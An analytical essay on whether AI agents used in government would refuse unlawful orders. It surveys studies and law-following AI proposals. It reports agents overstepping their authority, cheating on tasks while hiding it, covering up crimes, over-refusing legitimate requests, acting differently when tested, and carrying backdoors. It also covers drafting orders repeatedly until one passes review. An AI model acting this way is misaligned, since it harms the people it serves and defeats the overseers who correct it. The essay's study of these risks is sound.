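Telling the assistant to obey all applicable laws "regardless of user request" helped every model, but unevenly. When employees pressed for an exception, the instruction raised compliance with the law by an average of 76 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast and 7 points for GLM 4.7 Flash. An agency that uses such an instruction would therefore need to test it on its particular model to know whether it works.

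In 96% of the violations, the assistant's stated reasoning mentioned the regulation it was about to break, which could give courts and auditors written evidence that few officials would leave. Other agents were less open. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks that they could not complete honestly, and agents clearly explained the problem to the user in only 27% of the episodes in which they cheated.

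Rank alone seems to matter less than permission. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, had six models play pairs such as a police captain and a lieutenant. The models complied with improper requests 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points more often when the superior asked. GPT-5's rate rose from 5.2% to 7.4%. These increases are far smaller than the differences Milgram produced by changing who gave the orders, although some of the requests were as mild as asking for a dirty joke.

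### Breaking the law without an improper order

An agent can also break the law while carrying out an innocent request. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on innocent requests that a model could carry out either legally or illegally under European Union law, in six areas including data protection, discrimination and consumer protection. The share of legal actions ranged from 38.1% for Qwen3 14B to 55.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

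Lichkovski and colleagues then put the relevant articles of EU law into Gemini's instructions and told it to comply, but its results barely changed. The model failed to apply the law even when it had the text, so unfamiliarity with the law doesn't fully explain its results. The percentages are not very reliable, because the researchers expanded 60 handwritten requests to 600 with some loss of quality. In the worst category, the models used the necessary software function in only about 30% of runs, and the researchers discarded the rest.

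The models in that test are now old, but this type of failure still matters for government. A human check such as David Lebryk's objection starts when somebody notices that an instruction might be unlawful. If the instruction is lawful but the agent chooses an unlawful way to carry it out, the minister may not know there is anything to object to.

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) points to another gap in testing. Well-known experiments tested whether an agent would turn against its own company, while this one tested what an agent does when the company's interests conflict with the law. It reports that some agents covered up fraud and violent crime. An agent used in government may likewise be as dangerous if it is too loyal as if it rebels.

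### Saying no and acting on it

Some conversational tests give reassuring results, even for military orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight models received 322 prompts asking them to breach the laws of war, for example by giving advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of the prompts. According to the paper, such refusals are fragile and may not last when a model works with high autonomy.

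Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, measured how much a model's response to harmful requests changes when it acts instead of talking. They took the requests from an existing test. In the two main setups, the model either answered in words or was given software tools for carrying out the request and told to use them.

| Model | Refused in conversation | Refused when acting through tools |
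|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 67.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 45.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 78.0% |

All eight models refused less often, even when the tools were merely available and the models had instructions to reply in words. These are fairly small models with downloadable weights, so the largest commercial models may do better. But downloadable models are the ones a government can run without a supplier's consent, and most of the work in which AI could replace officials consists of actions such as stopping a payment or changing a record.

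Models' predictions about their own behaviour are also a poor guide to what they do. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, researchers asked five models whether they would take shortcuts in various dilemmas, then watched them work. The correlation between the models' answers and their behaviour was 0.30, weak enough to be chance with so few models. An agency therefore learns very little by asking a model, before buying it, whether it would obey an illegal order.

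### Elections, coups and requests for power

Few tests deal directly with abuses of state power. In Andrew Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* (2026), some leading models refused authoritarian requests put to them directly, but all of them complied when the request took the form of coding work. This is troubling because a ministry would mostly give an AI agent technical work, and officials seldom say when a database query is meant to find the opposition. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), which adapts Hall's test, uses 96 requests on eight subjects close to the historical cases, including election manipulation, military coups, surveillance and the suppression of opposition.

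*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with requests for help gaining power or reducing someone else's. The requests were set in government, diplomacy, the workplace and other settings, and never specified a method. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of requests to weaken another party, and 23.6% of requests to take another party's power for oneself. Refusals of this last kind of request rose from 13.8% when the loser was one person to 41.3% when it was a whole society. The models refused more often in the government setting than in the average setting. Individual models' overall refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35%.

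The models respond to the scale of a power grab, which is encouraging. But a higher refusal rate in this test is not necessarily better, because anyone who wins an election also takes power from the previous government, and a candidate is entitled to help with that. The requests don't specify how power would be taken, so the test cannot show whether a model distinguishes an election campaign from a coup. Martorell and colleagues also counted partial help as help and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have affected the rates.

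In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) studied models' attitudes rather than requests for help. They looked for three features of authoritarianism: support for harming people whom the authorities condemn, submission to authority, and strict attachment to convention. All 17 models often gave authoritarian answers to psychological questionnaires. But when given realistic requests to write about political issues, no finished model gave authoritarian answers more than about 8% of the time. Scores on the multiple-choice questionnaires did not predict which models would do worse on the realistic task, so they deserve little weight.

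More importantly, 15 of the 17 models became more authoritarian when Einwiller and colleagues used the system prompt to tell them to secretly promote authoritarian views. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused, and YandexGPT 5's answers hardly changed. For most models, then, a low score under neutral instructions shows only how they behave when an operator hasn't told them to act differently. In a government system, the operator would probably be the agency or the White House.

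### Refusals that protect the powerful

Models also refuse when they arguably should help. For *Blind Refusal* (2026), Pattison, Manuali and Lazar wrote 1,290 cases in which someone asks for help evading a rule. In most, there was a good reason to break the rule: the authority behind it was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, officials applied it unfairly, or the person's situation justified an exception. One case involved a journalist under authoritarian censorship. The rest involved fair rules, for comparison.

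Across 18 versions from seven model families, the models refused 75.4% of requests to evade defective rules. The share they helped with ranged from 7.7% for a version of GPT-5.4 mini to 58.0% for Grok-4. However, Grok-4 also helped people evade 33.5% of the fair rules, compared with an average of 4.2% for all models, so it was mostly more permissive rather than better at distinguishing defective rules from fair ones.

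More than half of the cases called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, so some refusals were sensible. But the models also refused 59.6% of the cases that did not call for such knowledge. They often considered the objection to the rule but still declined.

*Blind Refusal*, a Philosophy of Computing newsletter article about the research, pairs this result with Hall's: models tend to act on authoritarian directives and tend not to help people resist them. If both findings hold for the models that governments and citizens use, both tendencies would add to a ruler's power.

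Respect for rules is not always a fault, because an agent that treats a statute as binding could refuse a president's order to break it. Voters also have good reason to distrust software that decides for itself which laws to obey. But a ruler can also write the rules. Germany's civil service law of April 1933 was published in the official gazette, so an agent that respects every published rule would have applied it.

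A model's refusals can serve a government's interests as well as obstruct them. The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at the technology company Meta, tested ten commercial models for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). The models were more than twice as likely to refuse to write criticism of repressive leaders and governments as of permissive ones. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu found substantially higher refusal rates on political questions in models from China than in others, and attributed the difference to government censorship.

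### Disobedience that has nothing to do with the law

An agent may also do things that nobody ordered. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test called AuthorizationBench from 44 real incidents. In a typical incident, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to delete, and the agent deletes some of them itself. The researchers expanded these incidents into 286 tasks and ran them with four models and several settings. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the setup. Because the tasks come from known failures, the rate in everyday work could be much lower.

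Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so would cause direct harm and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference small enough to be chance. The rate was about the same whether agents reasoned more or less. Agents that consulted their principal before finishing the task overstepped less often than those that did not (14.0% against 21.6%), but the researchers did not assign agents to consult, so the consultation may not have caused the difference.

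An agent that sometimes ignores its principal is a useful check on a dictator only if it stops unlawful orders at a higher rate than lawful ones. Suppose an agent fails to carry out a fifth of its orders, whether or not they are lawful, and a government gives it 100 lawful orders and 10 unlawful ones. The agent would obstruct 20 lawful policies and two abuses, and the government could simply give the two unlawful orders again. Walters, by contrast, refused to act on Dean's list while his agency went on collecting taxes.

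Random disobedience also weakens the case for friction in government AI systems. An elected government can fairly complain about an agent that fails to carry out a fifth of its instructions, and the obvious remedy is to make the agent more obedient. If engineers do that without distinguishing lawful orders from unlawful ones, they will remove whatever resistance the agent had to abuse.

### Many copies of one model

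A refusal rate means something different for software than for a workforce. If 20% of officials would refuse an order, a leader who needs hundreds of them to carry it out will find that some refuse. When an agency uses one model instead, resistance depends on how that model behaves across its copies.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) shows how uniformly copies of a model can behave. The researchers recorded whether agents cheated when a teammate was silent, honest or dishonest, testing 60 agents from each model in each condition. No copy of Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in any condition, and every copy of GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in all of them. Copies of other models differed from each other. Between 73% and 83% of Kimi K3 agents cheated, depending on the teammate. DeepSeek V4 Pro was strongly influenced by its teammate, cheating in 45% of cases with an honest one and 98% with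 a dishonest one.

An unlawful order is much harder to keep secret when the people who see it vary in how they respond than when it is seen only by copies of a model that all behave alike. Suppose 100 officials see the order and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. If 100 identically behaving copies of a model see the order instead, and there is a 10% chance that the model is one that reports such orders, the chance of a report is only 10%. The real figure for officials would be lower because they influence each other, and the figure for copies could be higher because they can vary a little.

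Uniformity across copies of a model can also make refusal harder to get around. When Justice Department officials refused to dismiss Archibald Cox, Nixon could turn to the next in line until Robert Bork agreed. If every copy of a model reliably refused a particular order, trying another copy would not help, and a government would have to change the model or find people to do the work.

A government can usually find out in advance whether a model will refuse improper orders. A president who sounds out generals about a coup risks a leak, and Yoon's dinner conversations later became evidence against him. Trying an order on a model in private is much less risky, and an official can compare several models before choosing one. Köbis and colleagues found some evidence of how people use such a choice. When participants could choose who would report die rolls for them after seeing each candidate's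 past reports, they preferred dishonest candidates, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

### Facts that a model does not have

In most of these experiments, the model could see the evidence of wrongdoing. The purchasing assistant could read the regulation, and the die-roll agents could read the request to cheat. In government, however, the person giving the order often decides what the agent sees.

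Walters knew what the names on the list Dean gave him had in common, but an agent given only the names and told to check those people's tax returns would have had what looked like an ordinary tax task. Similarly, the Robodebt software processed tax records without access to the legal advice that the departments had kept to themselves.

Missing facts can also make an agent refuse a proper order. For example, an instruction to freeze a group's bank accounts looks like persecution to an agent that hasn't seen the court order allowing it. An agent with wide access to government records could check for itself, and might then spot more illegality than any one official could. But the same access makes an obedient agent dangerous, and the agent would still need a way to decide whom to believe when the records conflict.

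Laboratory tasks are also short, and a wrong choice in them hurts nobody. Models may behave better when they recognise a test, which is one reason Okamoto and colleagues set their test in an ordinary office chat. None of the experiments covers an operation that lasts for months and divides unlawful work among many agents so that each part looks harmless. Human officials have failed to refuse in that situation, as when staff at the tax agency built up its files on activists.

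Each result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested and the instructions it was given. The model's owner can retrain it, and a government that holds a copy of the weights can do so without telling the company that made it. Published test scores for the original would then no longer describe the system the government uses, and outsiders would need access to the altered version to find out what it refuses.

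## Proposals to make government AI refuse unlawful orders

Because current AI models refuse improper instructions unevenly, some legal scholars want the law to require government AI to refuse unlawful orders. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues develop this idea most fully in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that an AI agent should be loyal to its principal only within the law. It would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones.

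### Law-following agents and "AI henchmen"

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast this agent with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would do its principal more harm than good. A henchman might look law-abiding most of the time, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid attention. But a prosecutor could not offer it a plea bargain or threaten it with prison. Some buyers would want one, because every legal constraint limits what an agent can do for its owner.

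A prison example shows why the proposal focuses on government. A prisoner needs daily medicine for a month to save his sight, and the warden forges a doctor's note to withhold it as punishment. The prisoner could sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, and the state would probably pay the damages. That law allows suits only against a "person", so he could not sue an AI agent that did the same thing. If the state was immune and the agent had deceived the medical staff, he could sue nobody. Legislators could let people sue the government directly, but damages would not restore his sight.

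In August 2025 more than forty scholars met in Cambridge to discuss the idea. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants thought lawsuits could adequately control private companies' AI agents, but that few disputed that the threat of liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters officials.

The proposal may also appeal to people who think officials thwart elected governments. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, suggest that law-following agents might be even more loyal than human staff, as long as their orders were lawful. They would not stall a policy because they disliked it. But they would also carry out harsh orders that the law allows, such as, in Rozenshtein's example, opening a case against everyone who has overstayed a visa. Law-following AI would preserve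 only the resistance that officials base on legal objections.

### Which laws, and duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to give priority to the central parts of constitutional and criminal law and to basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence, rather than obey every law perfectly. For example, avoiding murder matters much more than avoiding jaywalking. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would apply the requirement first to the government's most coercive work, including surveillance, prosecution and prisons. It might not be necessary for an agent that designs leaflets for national parks.

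Language models can read statutes and court decisions directly, although earlier scholars often assumed that engineers would have to translate each law into computer code. The models have also become much better at legal reasoning. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, whereas OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But some of the experiments on AI agents showed that an agent can know the law and still break it.

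Another difficulty is that the law imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent is not one. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose a new category, the "legal actor", which would have duties but not necessarily rights. O'Keefe and colleagues compare an AI agent to a knife that could detect an imminent murder and retract its blade, and it would be reasonable to require such a knife to do so.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* cites existing models for imposing legal duties on AI agents without giving them legal personality. Spanish law recognises entities without legal personality, including some investment funds, that have their own tax numbers and assets and can be sued or fined. British authorised unit trusts are similar. A court could fine an AI agent in the same way if its owner had to set money aside for the purpose.

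Many offences also depend on what the accused knew or intended. Courts could infer this from the agent's instructions, the information it received and its written reasoning, though that reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. Some workshop participants objected that a fair trial would require giving the agent rights, such as a right to counsel or appeal. Others worried that blaming the agent would draw attention away from its developer.

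Congress could avoid most of these problems by forbidding agencies to use an AI agent that fails a test. It would not have to decide whether the agent itself can commit a crime, because the duty would fall on the agency and its officials, whom courts already know how to deal with.

### A president's order to kill a rival

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the danger with a story set in 2032. President Palmer is losing her re-election campaign to Senator Stephens but would do better against his running mate. The armed forces have AI advisers that can pass on a president's orders when the defence secretary is out of reach. Palmer uses one of them to secretly order a group of AI agents called Cyber SEAL Team Six to assassinate Stephens.

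The agents learn that Stephens will cross a bridge in Michigan on a self-driving campaign bus. They take control of the bus and steer it off the bridge, killing everyone on board. They hide their identity by sending their messages through anonymous relays and imitating the coding style of foreign hackers.

The killing is murder and an unlawful attack on a civilian, even if Palmer has immunity from prosecution for ordering it. If all these agents followed the law, the adviser should refuse to pass on the order, and the plan should fail at the first step. If a human aide delivered the order instead, the team should refuse as soon as it read what Palmer wanted.

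Palmer might therefore hide her purpose. She could ask one agent for the senator's schedule and another for security flaws in the bus, information that a team protecting Stephens would also need. A third agent, told to take over the moving bus, should still refuse, because hijacking a vehicle is illegal whoever is on board. A general duty to obey criminal law would cover this step, but a rule against assassination might not. If a human hacker carried out the last step instead, the agents might all lack the information they need to refuse.

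The agent's refusal would not necessarily warn Stephens either. Palmer could look for people to do the job, and Stephens would know nothing about it unless the agent also had a duty to report.

### Tests before an agency can use an agent

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to pass a test of whether they follow the law before being deployed in high-risk government roles, because punishment after the event works poorly against governments. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress make passing such a test a condition of agencies' funding to buy and run AI agents. In their example, an agent at the tax agency singles out the president's opponents for audits. It might leave no record of a decision to target them, which would make the audits hard to challenge in court.

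O'Keefe and colleagues suggest further ways to enforce the requirement. Courts could cancel regulatory orders issued by a henchman. Government agents could refuse to deal with any agent without a certificate. Chip makers could build hardware that runs only certified agents, which would help when a government has its own copy of a model.

All of these measures depend on a test that works. The proposal acknowledges that present training methods offer no strong guarantee of lawful behaviour, and that a "backdoor" might let someone switch off an agent's legal limits with a secret phrase. *The Law-Following AI Framework* warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully when it detects a test and differently afterwards. It recommends checking for this and monitoring agents after deployment. It also suggests a new review after any major retraining, just as a regulated fund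 needs approval for important changes.

### The developers' own rules

AI companies already ask their models to respect the law. Anthropic's 2023 constitution, a list of principles used in training, included a preference for answers "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec, which described how its models should behave, required them to comply with "applicable laws". O'Keefe and colleagues took these rules as a sign that companies consider it feasible for models to follow the law, but said it was unclear how well the models obeyed the rules.

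Both companies have since rewritten their rules. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. It also says that when Claude's aims conflict, Claude should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Claude can openly decline a task, as Lebryk did at the Treasury, but should not secretly sabotage it.

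OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026 is based on faithfulness to human intent, and it treats instructions as usually the clearest guide to what people want. It requires the model to stay within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and remain subject to human oversight.

Anthropic's rule covers some cases that law-following AI does not, because a leader can concentrate power illegitimately without breaking a law. But it also requires a model trained by a private company to judge what is legitimate. The emphasis on oversight creates another problem for government use, because an agent that accepts correction can refuse an order and then accept retraining that removes the refusal. Whether it keeps refusing therefore depends on who has the authority to correct it.

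Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, so it may not apply to the Pentagon's Claude Gov. OpenAI's document describes how the company wants its models to behave, but outsiders can't tell from it how the company has configured a model for a classified contract. Officials would need to inspect and test the version they use.

### When the president's lawyers approve the order

The US president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. Presidents usually leave this to the attorney general, who relies on the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If that office wrote an opinion saying that Senator Stephens was working for a foreign enemy and was a lawful target, an AI agent that always accepted such opinions would help kill him. But an agent that ignored them would be putting its own reading of the law above that of the government's lawyers.

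O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting the agent rely on its own judgement, but fear that it might reach very unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing to have the agent predict what a court would decide. The agent would have to ignore the possibility of bribing the judge or getting a pardon, since neither makes an act lawful. This method works poorly for the many rules that bind the executive but rarely come before a court.

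Predicting whether an order is illegal also does not settle how much legal risk the agent should accept. If the agent refused every order that was more likely than not to be illegal, it would block many policies that courts would eventually allow. If it refused only when illegality was almost certain, it would probably reject the assassination but accept the 2025 pause in foreign aid, which divided the Supreme Court. The second approach resembles soldiers' duty to refuse clearly illegal orders. It is easier to defend in a democracy, but it leaves most disputed orders to the courts.

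A law requiring AI agents to reject some of the president's legal interpretations might face a constitutional challenge. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that it would be valid, but they want the case for it to be "airtight" because the current Supreme Court is receptive to broad claims of executive power. They wrote this a year before *Trump v. Slaughter*, which gives more reason for caution.

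*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, who often find that earlier cases support more than one answer and choose between them using principles such as justice or good policy. An AI agent would have to make similar choices, and its developers would have to decide how it makes them. Participants at the Cambridge workshop asked whether an agent should follow a law's wording or its purpose.

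A single interpretation of the law could govern every government AI agent at once, whereas a human judge's choice normally affects one case until other courts follow it. Making the agents follow the courts would not completely solve this, because a single district judge might then be able to change how every agent behaved. O'Keefe and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

Kolt (2026) warns in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI agents may eventually write, interpret and enforce the law as well as having to obey it. If the White House used one model to draft legal opinions and another to check orders against them, it could influence both the orders and the standard for judging them. Law-following AI therefore depends on judges and legislators who can reach their own conclusions about the law.

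### Unjust laws and excessive enforcement

An agent that follows the law would also follow unjust laws. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that laws passed in a democracy have more legitimacy than moral rules chosen by an AI company, and that courts can settle disputes about what those laws mean. They do not claim that law should be an agent's only constraint.

This answer is persuasive while legislators and courts remain independent, but weak once a ruler controls them. A law-following agent in Germany in 1933 might have objected to the irregular votes behind the Enabling Act. But if it accepted the act, it would have had little legal basis for rejecting the purge of the civil service.

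*The Law-Following AI Framework* argues that an agent that follows only the wording of a law might find a technically legal way to do what the law was meant to prevent. Asking the agent to respect the law's purpose would require it to make moral and social judgements, which brings back the disputes about values that law-following AI was supposed to avoid.

Perfect obedience to the law can cause harm too. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues gives the example of European privacy law, parts of which regulators rarely enforce. Fully automatic compliance could make those parts far stricter in practice than legislators intended. An agent might also learn to refuse requests from men more often than from women because men commit more violent crime, and this could be unlawful discrimination. In war, an overcautious weapon that refused to fire at a lawful target could endanger the soldiers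 relying on it.

### Power for developers and for the executive

Refusals built into a model can give its developer influence over the government, as the Pentagon complained in its dispute with Anthropic. Law-following AI reduces this influence by taking its limits from legislators and courts, but the developer still trains the model to interpret those limits. Congress could reduce the developer's discretion by specifying which laws the model must follow and publishing the standards for testing it.

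The executive has even more control over an agent that it runs itself. It chooses the model, writes its instructions, supplies it with facts and may be able to retrain it. The executive can also pressure the testers if they work for an agency whose head the president can dismiss.

An office that reports to Congress would be more independent. Even after *Slaughter*, it could probably test an agent and publish the results, which Congress could use when deciding what to fund. Giving the office power to license or ban agents would be legally riskier, because that looks more like executive power.

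### Checks outside the model

The scholars writing in Lawfare also ask whether institutions could restrain government AI without relying on the model's own judgement. They raise most of these ideas as open questions.

Using several suppliers would help only if more than one of their models had to accept an order before it was carried out. Suppose two models each accept a particular unlawful order 60% of the time, independently. The order goes through 36% of the time if both must accept it, but 84% of the time if officials can use whichever model accepts it. Requiring both to accept would also block more lawful orders. If each model wrongly refuses 5% of them, nearly 10% would fail to get through. Models with similar training may also make the same mistakes, which would reduce the benefit of requiring more than one.

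Requiring human sign-off would again give an official the chance to refuse an unlawful order, but only if that official had time to examine the case. An agency that handles 100,000 cases a day might have enough staff to examine only 2,000. It would therefore make sense to reserve human approval for actions that are hard to reverse, such as an arrest or a mass cancellation of payments. These officials would also need job protection, or the executive could replace anyone who refused.

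Logs can help outsiders find abuses that no official has reported. Lawfare's scholars ask whether government AI could send automatic updates to congressional committees, comply with their subpoenas or report suspected wrongdoing. They also suggest that a separate AI system might audit secret work without revealing sensitive information. These arrangements would need to be outside the president's control to be useful, since he can dismiss inspectors general. Committees run by the president's party might still ignore the reports, so members of both parties should receive them.

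An agent could also comply automatically with court orders. Once it had confirmed that an order was genuine, it would stop the prohibited action without waiting for its agency's permission. Designers could make it respond the same way to a binding vote in parliament, such as the one that ended martial law in South Korea. Compliance would be easiest to automate for clear orders to stop. Orders to treat people fairly or reconsider a decision would still need interpretation, and the system would have to check whether a higher court had changed or suspended an order.

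Finally, Congress could approve each AI system for particular tasks. Legislators would decide in advance, for example, whether an AI tax agent could choose whom to audit. Approving thousands of systems individually would be very slow, and legislators would need technical help to judge them. Congress could limit the requirement to coercive powers and require a new approval when an agency changed the model or its purpose. But a president whose party controlled Congress might easily get a dangerous system approved.

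### Peterson's model of inherited procedures

A government can learn how to get around the rules and tests that restrained its predecessor. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) models this problem mathematically. Before an agency can rely on AI for legal decisions, it needs a review process with fixed criteria and records. The process passes some proposed actions and flags others for delay, revision or rejection. Peterson calls the boundary between passed and flagged actions the "alignment surface". A later government can keep submitting drafts until a harmful action passes.

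In the model, safeguards are already in place when agencies come under pressure to cut costs. The agencies decide how widely to use AI review and how far to standardise it. A new executive then inherits the system. If that executive is an autocrat, he can break the rules openly or look for ways to weaken democracy that still pass review.

Repeated attempts make the second approach powerful. Suppose each draft has a 1% chance of passing review and causing lasting damage. With one independent draft for each of ten procedures, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With 50 drafts for each, it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. In a traditional agency, the leader would have to persuade many officials with different views, any of whom might leak the plan.

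Standardisation makes open abuse easier to detect, but also helps insiders learn what will pass. In the main version of the model, Peterson combines the two risks in this formula:

F = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + ηxs

F is the probability that an autocrat removes effective limits on his power, and F₀ is the probability that he does so through open abuse. The exponent μ measures his ability to find harmful actions that pass review, which grows with the scale of AI review (x) and the degree of standardisation (s). μ₀ is the risk that exists without this system, and η measures how easily insiders can exploit it.

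The table below uses invented numbers to show how the risk can fall and then rise. It assumes that μ₀ = 0, ηx = 0.5 and F₀ = 0.6(1 − s)².

| Standardisation (s) | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse that passes review succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Partial (0.5) | 15% | 22% | 34% |
| Full (1) | 0% | 39% | 39% |

Early standardisation prevents so much open abuse that the total risk falls. Later steps prevent less, while insiders continue to benefit from more predictable rules, so the total risk rises again. This reversal depends on Peterson's assumptions and on the numbers chosen. The model contains no data from real agencies, so a government can't use it to work out how much standardisation is too much.

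In Peterson's model, records that help overseers find and challenge abuse reduce the risk, whereas uniform pass marks that insiders can learn increase it. Most reforms have both effects, and Peterson does not conclude that governments should abandon records or review. Governments can limit the danger by restricting how many drafts political leaders can test, separating the people who test actions from those who carry them out, and reversing harmful decisions quickly. They should do this early, because agencies that come to depend on AI review may keep much of it even after the pressure to save money passes.

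The same problem would affect law-following agents. Palmer's staff would learn from each refusal which wording had failed, and they could keep rewriting the order. If the system sent a record of every rejected draft to somebody outside the executive, that person could see the repeated attempts and might be able to intervene before one succeeded.
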